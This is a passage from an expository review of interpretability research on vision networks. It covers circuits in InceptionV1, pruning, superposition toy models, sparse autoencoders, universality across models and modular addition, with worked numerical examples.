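They also tested their understanding on a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 are rotated versions of single features, such a network should learn the same features. It did learn curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur-parting detectors, although its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it. The prediction could have failed, but the team that made it also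 judged whether the features matched.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such symmetries. Its theorem implies that if a whole network is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable, its individual layers are equivariant too. Identifiable roughly means that the function the network computes determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the neurons. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for a large class of networks and only conjecture it for others. The theorem seems to explain mirrored dog heads better than rotated curves. A photograph of a dog keeps its label when flipped left to right, so a good classifier should treat both versions alike. But photographs are nearly always upright, and training doesn't force the whole classifier to cope with rotation.

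### Editing and rebuilding circuits

A convincing interpretation of a diagram of weights can still be wrong about what the network does with them. "Zoom In" proposed testing such interpretations by editing the weights, but left this test for later in the case of the dog-head circuit. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that when the team made one such edit, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result follows from the two-pathway account and would be surprising if the network ignored head direction. It also shows an effect on the network's final answers, which none of the seven arguments about curve detectors did. How strongly it supports the account depends on how many right-facing animals the network got wrong and whether it still recognised left-facing ones.

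*Curve Circuits* tests a longer chain of reasoning with handmade curve detectors. The team wrote a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge detectors feed into line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed into the full curve detectors. A mistake about any of these layers could have spoiled the match with InceptionV1's own detectors. Equivariance kept the program short, because the team could write one template and rotate it. The copy is less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture, so the program captures the main procedure but not everything the original weights do.

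Both successes come from parts of the network the team had studied closely. Olah estimated in the same talk that they understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. For most of the network, then, the claim that people can understand the circuits was still an extrapolation.

### Small weights and a missing ReLU

The published circuits leave out most of the connections. Each neuron gets input from many others, and researchers usually study only the largest weights, although a hundred weights of 0.02 can together contribute as much as one weight of 2. Voss and colleagues found the long tail of small weights impractical to examine, and they don't know how much of the computation depends on it. They suspect that it could be important, because polysemantic neurons may carry some of their features through many weak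 connections.

The diagrams also simplify the weights they do show. Many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, get their input through a "bottleneck", a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the previous layer to fewer channels before the larger convolution. The bottleneck channels are often polysemantic and hard to label. To avoid them, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and show the product as one connection between the wider layers. This leaves out the ReLU that the network applies between the two convolutions.

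Skipping a layer in this way can make a pattern easier to see. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b combines several detectors of boundaries between colour and black and white. Multiplying the weights one layer further back shows that together these detectors respond to a lack of colour in the centre.

Multiplying the weights can also hide the pattern completely. Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries by combining high-low frequency detectors for both directions, fine to smooth and smooth to fine. The formula for dog heads roughly describes this neuron too, if L and R stand for the amount of fine detail on the left and on the right. Without the two ReLUs, the formula becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is 0 for every image. Going by the multiplied weights, fine detail therefore seems to hardly affect neuron 345, although it can strongly excite or inhibit the neuron depending on where it is.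 For such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the effects on particular images, or at the largest effect one neuron can have on another.

### Pruning: how few connections are enough?

One way to find out whether the omitted weights matter is to delete them. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) automated this in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They pick a neuron, remove kernels (the small grids of weights that join one channel to another) from the layers before it, and compare the neuron's values with and without them. They don't retrain the network, so whatever remains was already part of it.

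Trying every combination of kernels would take far too long, so the researchers score each kernel and keep the highest-scoring ones. Their preferred score multiplies each value in the kernel's output by the rate at which the chosen neuron changes with that value, then averages the absolute values of the products. If a kernel's output is 3 at some position and the neuron changes by 0.5 for each unit of that output, this position contributes 1.5 to the average. A kernel with small weights can still score high if its effect on the neuron is large.

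Hamblin and colleagues ran the method on 60 neurons in each of several ImageNet networks, including an Inception network and ResNet18, and measured the correlation between the neurons' values before and after pruning on 2,000 random photographs. Pruning by scores of this kind preserved the neurons' responses better than keeping the largest weights did. This is a reason for caution about circuits that researchers chose by weight alone. It isn't a direct test of those circuits, because the comparison ranked weights across many layers, while "Zoom In" mostly looks at the largest weights into one neuron at a time.

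The results varied widely between neurons. Hamblin and colleagues examined all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to push unneeded weights towards zero. With half of the relevant kernels, every neuron's correlation with its original values stayed above 0.99. With fewer kernels, the correlation fell quickly for some neurons but stayed high for others even after 99.9% were removed. For one neuron in AlexNet's third layer, 13 kernels out of 12,864 were enough for a high correlation. Its feature visualisation looks complicated, but the strongest path through the pruned circuit seems to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre. So some neurons have circuits small enough to draw in full, back to the pixels, while others need many more connections. Pruning could also remove a neuron's rare responses without much changing its correlation over random photographs.

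The method can also isolate the connections behind a neuron's response to a particular image, and Hamblin and colleagues used this to test the idea that networks build circles from curves. They took a neuron that seemed to detect concentric circles and showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes in the same orientation, but not to those in other orientations. Two such circuits for different orientations shared fewer than 10% of their kernels. The neuron therefore combines largely separate curve circuits, which is another example of a union over cases. The same approach split a neuron that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders into two circuits, which shared most of their first layer but diverged in later layers. When the researchers split the images at random instead,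 the two circuits were nearly the same.

Pruning can also produce a circuit that works better than the original network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes circuits for whole image categories and scores how well each can stand in for the output neuron it came from. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. But removing connections often raised the score at first, and the median peak was 188% of the unpruned score, with 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to resolve conflicts between competing pathways, which is unnecessary once the competitors are removed. If so, a high-scoring circuit can still be a poor description of the network, because it leaves out inhibition that the full network depends on. A different set of connections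 might also score as well, a problem that is easier to study in small networks.

### Networks with skip connections

An early objection to "Zoom In" was that newer networks might not build wholes out of parts. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a network that has them, a layer with input h passes on h + F(h), where F is the function the layer computes, so each layer can make a small correction to its input. A very deep network might therefore refine its representation of the image gradually, without forming clear stages such as lines, then curves, then circles.

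The first evidence against this was limited. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50, a network with skip connections, but did not compare the weights that produce them. The pruning study included ResNet18, which also has skip connections, and there too a small part of the network was often enough to preserve a neuron's responses. Neither finding shows how these networks combine their features.

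More detailed evidence comes from vision transformers, which have largely the same kind of skip connection but a very different design. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and uses an operation called attention to pass information between patches. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) described these totals in terms of features. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the layer's values with a few active features from a large set. They then labelled about 6,600 of the features by hand.

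One transformer contains a circuit for curves that closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector in the next layer. Line detectors then combine into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors together form a more complex detector for the upper half of a curve. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

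The objection was partly right, though. The skip connections do preserve features from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network refined its representation gradually. The Granny Smith feature continues to the last layer, and many strongly connected features in neighbouring layers point in nearly the same direction. The transformer seems to combine parts into wholes at some points and mostly pass features along at others.

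### How the transformer circuits were found, and a test of one

To find a circuit for a particular photograph, Kim, Kim and colleagues start in the last layer and choose the features that matter most for the logit of the correct class. In the layer before, they choose the features with the strongest edges to those, and so on back to the first layer. They estimate the strength of the edge from feature u to feature d as

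I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the class's logit minus the average logit and u′ is the median value of u across the dataset. If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, d rises by 2 for each unit of u, and u is 3 above its median, the estimated contribution to m is 3.

They measured how well circuits account for the network's answers on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. A circuit's faithfulness is 0% if its m is the same as an empty circuit's and 100% if its m is the same as the full model's. For example, if m is 10 for the full model, 2 for an empty circuit and 8 for the chosen circuit, the faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The figures below summarise the results over a range of circuit sizes for a transformer trained on labelled photographs (ViT), one trained without labels (DINOv2) and one trained on images with captions (CLIP).

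| Faithfulness (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Circuits of features do much better than circuits of neurons, which supports the decision in "Zoom In" to define features as directions and not only as neurons. Faithfulness measures only the final answer, so a high score does not prove that the edges are right. To test the edges, Kim, Kim and colleagues ablated features in one layer of a circuit and measured how far the circuit's later features fell. The scores were 54% to 55%, against 31% to 36% for random circuits. The edges are clearly better than chance, but the evidence for them is weaker than the faithfulness figures alone suggest.

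These circuits are also further from the weights than those in "Zoom In". Their edges are effects estimated for one photograph, whereas the grid of weights between two curve detectors is the same for every image. To keep the circuits small, Kim, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all the patches. Their diagrams can therefore show that wheels contribute to a vehicle, but not that the wheels have to be at the bottom. The diagrams also don't show how attention moves information between patches. Some include an error node for the part of a layer that the features don't capture.

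Even so, a circuit of this kind can predict the effect of an edit. The circuit for one photograph of a freight car contained features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet, but it doesn't make something a freight car. Kim, Kim and colleagues found similar misleading features in six other classes, each from the circuit for a single photograph, and ablated them. They then measured how well the network distinguished photographs of the class from photographs with only the misleading feature, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all of a class's training images, reached 0.917.

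## Superposition: when features and neurons do not match

The transformer circuits in the previous section accounted for the network's answers much better when their nodes were directions than when they were single neurons. One likely reason is that many neurons have no single meaning. For example, the cat-and-car neuron mentioned earlier, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues report that it isn't responding to anything these have in common. Its feature visualisations clearly show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

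Such polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. Suppose neuron 55 has a weight of 0.5 to a later neuron that responds to vans and to kittens. The weight makes sense as a link from car fronts to vans, or from cat faces to kittens, but it also links cat legs to vans. This one weight covers six possible connections. With five meanings on each side, it would cover 25, and no one could examine them separately.

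Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggests where these neurons come from. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several dog detectors, a motif that Olah and colleagues call superposition. They concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", since the network had already separated cars from everything else and then mixed them up again. Their explanation, which in 2020 was a guess based on a few circuits, is that sharing saves neurons and that a later layer can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

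### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of made-up features. Each is 0 most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into fewer numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers declare important.

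The simplest case has two features and one hidden neuron. With W = (1, −1), the neuron's value is x₁ − x₂, so a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value indicates the second. This fails only when both features are present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average error for features that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The error is p if the neuron stores one feature and ignores the other, and 2p² if the two features share it. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

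With five equally important features and two hidden neurons, each feature present 5% of the time, the trained network arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon. If they all have length 1, they are

(1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59), (0.31, −0.95)

The first neuron responds to all five features and the second to four, so both are polysemantic. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours are 72° apart, which gives 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, which gives −0.81. The matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps:

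```
 1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31
 0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81
-0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81
-0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31
 0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00
```

If only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, the sums before the bias are the first column. ReLU turns the two large negative overlaps into 0. The two overlaps of 0.31 remain, but a negative bias can remove them. With a bias of −0.45 and directions about 1.2 times as long, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. This adjustment also shrinks weak features or turns them into 0. For example, a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks make a milder adjustment of this kind.

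The arrangement fails when several features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the same network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. Such errors are tolerable when features are sparse, because they are then rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more, compared with 81% if each is present 50% of the time. When features are nearly always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are hidden neurons never helps.

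Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model, in which features usually occur independently. Real features often occur together, as wheels and car windows do. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Its directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so the overlap between the two words is useful. Overlap in a real network is therefore not always noise. Such arrangements appeared mainly when the hidden layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights.

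A polysemantic neuron does not always indicate superposition. Suppose two neurons store features a and b as 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition and how much from other causes. The cat-and-car neuron alone can't show whether superposition is the cause. The car circuit is better evidence because it shows one feature spread over neurons that have other uses, but it doesn't show that the layer holds more features than neurons.

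### Connections that nobody needs

Even if we found the right directions, the weights would still be hard to read. The pentagon network only has to copy each feature to its own output, so its ideal weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Someone who read the matrix above as a circuit would conclude that feature 3 strongly inhibits feature 1, but this connection exists only because five directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other.

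In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and propose two ways to identify them. One is to subtract the ideal weights, which are the weights training would produce if each connection between features could be set separately. The other is to delete each connection in turn and count it as interference if the loss does not rise.

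Training the network twice also helps to separate useful weights from interference. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Separating the weights is harder with a single network. When the note's toy networks had to compute something more complicated than a copy, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Keeping only the largest weights would then keep some interference and discard some of the real circuit. Like the pruning results, this is a reason for caution about circuits that researchers chose by weight alone.

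The note presents its results as preliminary, like early findings shared at a lab meeting. Both definitions also take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model, so the note tests substitutes that need less, such as a connection's average effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which connections to keep. On a toy network of this kind, with 128 by 128 connections, removing the connections that the method ranked lowest reduced the loss below the original network's, as one would expect if those weights were noise. But interference weights still affect the real network's outputs, and may be one reason tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a classifier. Predicting every answer therefore requires including them, even though someone can work out what a circuit is for without them.

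### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

In the toy model the researchers know the features in advance. In InceptionV1 they have to find them, and the most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which also supplied the transformer features in the previous section. It describes a layer's values h as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a feature value fᵢ that is zero or positive:

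h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

There are usually several times as many directions as neurons. Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty, which in the original version is proportional to the total of the feature values. In the pentagon, the point (1, 0) can be described exactly as feature 1 with the value 1, or as features 2 and 5 with the value 1.62 each. The values total 1 in the first description and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is the right one.

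Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The autoencoders separated one neuron in layer conv2d1, which the circuits team could not categorise, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and some more complex patterns. They split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

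The curve detectors allowed a stricter test because earlier work had described them thoroughly. Using the same kind of drawn curves as Cammarata and colleagues, Gorton found features that match the known detectors and others that fill several of the gaps between their orientations. The network therefore represents curves at those orientations without having a neuron for each. This is especially good evidence for treating features as directions, since the new features passed a test designed for neurons.

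The autoencoder split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The third feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the researcher's choice of penalty affects which features appear.

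Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have shown how common they are. To save computing power, Gorton trained the autoencoders for the two latest layers on only one of the parallel branches in each Inception module, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found many features spread over several branches, though curve detectors were among the most concentrated. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features spread over more than one layer.

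### Different features from the same network

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, which should not happen if they recover the features a network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even when they compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others, and many of these had sensible descriptions.

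The size of an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller autoencoders miss features, while the features of larger ones are often combinations of features from a smaller one. No size seems to give a list that is both complete and made of indivisible features. Shi and colleagues also describe a control experiment in which the directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions correspond to anything the network uses.

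The disagreement looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the layer's space in each run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing it up in different ways.

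How far this applies to InceptionV1 is uncertain. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between small autoencoders, and between those trained with the original kind of penalty. Gorton's autoencoders were small and used that kind of penalty, but Gorton's paper doesn't compare autoencoders trained from different random starts. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report such comparisons. The worry for the first claim of "Zoom In" is mainly about the word "fundamental". The important features may well be stable, but if a region of a layer can be divided into features in several equally good ways, none of those divisions is the fundamental one.

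### What to expect from a small network

In the toy model built by Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of hidden neurons also doubled the number of stored features, so the amount of sharing depended on how sparse the features were and not on the size of the network. A network with few neurons is therefore not necessarily full of superposition. For a digit classifier, the amount depends on how many useful features the task offers per neuron and how rarely they occur together. In a very narrow hidden layer, the most valuable features should have their own directions, others should share directions, and the rest should be missing. The features can be individual training examples as well as strokes or curves, since a network can store both in superposition.

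The toy model mainly stores features, but a classifier has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments on whether trained networks can also compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, and the network did better than one that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs in the set-up and disappeared without it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without the mixing, it ignored half of the inputs if the loss was the usual squared error. It computed all 100 approximately, using five to seven neurons for each, when the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Whether a small network shares its neurons can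 therefore depend on the loss function as well as on the number of neurons.

### Reading a Boolean formula from shared neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied very small networks. One has 16 inputs, each true (1) or false (0), a hidden layer of 16 neurons and a single output. It learned a formula built from eight pairs of inputs, such as inputs 3 and 11, or inputs 9 and 13. The formula is true if both inputs in at least one pair are true.

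A neuron can detect one such pair by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. Eight neurons would therefore be enough. The trained network instead detects each pair with a group of neurons, which Adler and colleagues call the pair's code. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 both have positive weights to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. The codes overlap, and neuron 4 belongs to four of them.

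Neuron 4 is therefore ambiguous on its own. It fires for inputs 3 and 11, which should make the answer true, but also for inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs. The group distinguishes these cases much more clearly, because inputs 3 and 11 share six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4. Other neurons count against a true answer. For example, neuron 3 has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4 and a negative weight to the output, so it cancels the false signal from those inputs. It hardly reacts to inputs 3 and 11, because its weights from them have opposite signs.

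Someone who knows what to look for can read the formula from the first layer of weights alone. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of each input's weights and paired each input with the one whose weights were most similar. They tested this on networks and formulas of various sizes, with ten random formulas for each. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the method nearly always recovered every pair. This supports the second claim of "Zoom In" in a case where single neurons are close to useless. However, the researchers knew that the answer would consist of pairs, which someone studying a digit classifier could not assume.

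The network shared neurons between pairs even though it had twice as many neurons as pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that this happens because far more solutions use overlapping codes than use one neuron per pair, so training is much more likely to reach an overlapping one. They haven't proved this, but Shi and colleagues describe other small models in which random starting weights also produced polysemantic neurons despite there being more than enough neurons. Adding neurons to a small classifier may therefore not be enough to make each one readable.

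Too few neurons cause a different problem. In a second set of experiments, the formulas combined groups of four inputs, chosen from 32, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Roughly half of the neurons counted towards a true answer, and about half of their weights were positive, so a network with j neurons had about j/2 × 32/2 = 8j of these positive weights. Each group needs four of them for every neuron in its code, so k groups can have codes of about 2j/k neurons on average. The networks began to make mistakes when there were about as many groups as neurons, which leaves about two neurons per code. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks switched to another method, a "Plan B", once the codes no longer fitted. These networks never computed many more features than they had neurons, although the pentagon network stores five features in two.

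## Universality: whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

The formula networks in the previous section all used overlapping codes, but the codes differed from network to network. Whether the networks learned the same circuit depends on how closely two circuits must match to count as the same. In its third claim, "Zoom In" says only that "analogous" features and circuits form across models and tasks, which could mean at least four different things.

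### Four claims under one name

| Claim | What two networks have in common |
|---|---|
| Similar representations | They treat the same inputs as alike |
| Matching features | Each has a neuron or direction for the same property, such as a curve |
| Matching circuits | They also compute that feature from the same earlier features, with the same pattern of weights |
| Matches across tasks and sizes | Their features or circuits match even though they learned different tasks or have very different numbers of neurons |

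Similar representations are the easiest form of universality to find and the least informative. Suppose that one network stores features a and b in separate neurons, while another has the two neurons 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b) from the previous section. An input with only a and an input with only b are about 1.4 apart in both networks. The two representations are therefore identical under any comparison of distances, although no neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other. Both networks have directions for a and b, but a researcher can't work out from the distances which directions to look for.

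Comparing neurons directly has a different weakness, because neurons that detect different features can still be highly correlated. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not accept this as proof of matching features. Their example is a fur-texture detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and ten others show other furry animals. If the first neuron fires for all 110 and the second only for the dogs, their correlation is 0.95. Telling them apart requires unusual images, such as a patch of fur by itself or a statue of a dog. The problem is worse when the training images vary little. In two digit classifiers, a detector for 7s and a detector for the bar at the top of a 7 could look like the same neuron.

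Olah and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for evidence of universality. Researchers should first characterise several features carefully and show that these same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To show that circuits also match, they should then find the same features across several layers of each model and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

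### From four image models to 162

By 2020, researchers agreed that the first layer of a network trained on photographs learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle, but it was unclear whether later layers also learn the same features across networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a few low-level features in networks trained on Places365 and in plain convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet done a proper comparison and did not know whether such features were "the exception or the rule".

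The high-low frequency detectors are the more persuasive example because nobody had expected to find them in even one network. But both families are found in early layers, and moving from ImageNet to Places365 is only a modest change of task. There was less evidence for matching circuits. The best evidence so far is the later vision transformer whose curve circuit resembles InceptionV1's.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models. They ran each model on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the values in the layer before the output. For each model, they used these values to calculate how similar each pair of photographs was, then broke the table of similarities into 50 "dimensions". Each dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more, and the product of two photographs' loadings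 is the amount that dimension adds to their similarity. For example, if a dimension for animals gives a dog 0.9 and a cat 0.8, it adds 0.72 to the similarity between them.

To score a dimension, the researchers paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. A dimension's universality is then

u = average of cos²(w, w′) over the other 161 models

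where w lists its loadings and w′ those of its partner. Take four photographs, of a dog, a cat, a cup and a car. If w is (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) and w′ is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), the cosine is 0.60 and its square 0.36. The researchers also corrected for overlap that would occur by chance, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match everywhere.

The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only 64% of the achievable score. Most models had some highly universal dimensions and some that were nearly unique to them. People shown the photographs with the highest loadings could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together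 with appearance. Removing a dimension peculiar to one model damaged the account of that model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one, so these dimensions were not just noise.

A model's average universality did not correlate reliably with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). Convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly, and models trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored no higher than those trained on the usual one. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. They suspect that the visual world does, partly because models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex.

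However, most of the comparisons of training data swapped one large, varied collection for another. Networks with narrower training scored lower. Twenty-five networks of the same design, each trained on a single visual task such as removing noise, had group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. In another set of four, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Digits are narrower still, so a digit classifier would probably score low too, although photographs of objects would be a strange test for it.

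These results partly support the claim that different networks learn similar representations. They don't show that the networks learn the same features, because a dimension describes a pattern in which inputs a model represents as similar, not a neuron or direction inside the model. A dimension that groups dogs could also depend on fur in one model and on body shape in another. The study did not compare circuits.

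### Filters learned from digits and from photographs

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compares the weights themselves, using about 1.46 billion 3 by 3 filters from 647 trained networks. Most came from public models, but the researchers also trained their own networks on simple datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs only 32 pixels wide).

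Gavrikov and Keuper scaled each 3 by 3 filter so that its largest weight had size 1, then described its nine weights as a sum of nine basic patterns. They compared networks by how the amounts of each pattern were distributed across their filters, with a score of 0 meaning identical distributions. Retraining a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights changed the distribution very little, by less than 0.00053. MobileNetV2, a different design, varied more, by up to 0.026.

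Differences between training sets were also small on the whole. The networks trained on handwriting were all far larger than the task required, so many of their filters were close to zero or were scaled copies of one another. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the larger differences in their collection to such "degenerated" layers, not to new kinds of pattern. Among the networks trained on photographs, those trained on CIFAR-10 had more filters near zero than those trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

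Similar filters are weaker evidence of universality than matching features, because what a filter detects depends on its input. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right detects an edge if its input is brightness. If its input is a channel for fur, it detects the side of a furry region. Two networks could also connect the same filters in entirely different ways, so similar filters alone don't show that a network trained on digits has curve detectors like InceptionV1's.

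The networks for simple datasets were also large, with designs such as AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1 adapted to low-resolution images. The study therefore provides some evidence about simple data in large networks, but almost no evidence about networks with few neurons. A digit classifier without convolution has no such filters to compare. A later section covers how far digit classifiers agree when they start from different weights.

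### Modular addition on a circle

Exact arithmetic allows a stricter comparison of networks, because researchers can hope to work out everything a small network does. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by n. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 when n = 12, as on a clock. This is a classification task, and the network produces one logit for each of the n possible answers.

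Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a solution that Nanda and colleagues had found in a trained transformer. The network first places each number on a circle, at the angle wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is called the frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). Trigonometry gives the coordinates of the summed angle:

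cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = 0.5

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)). The logit is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is small, and with n = 59 it would be only 0.006. Trained networks therefore usually add up the logits from several frequencies. With k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, so the mistakes that score well are different ones:

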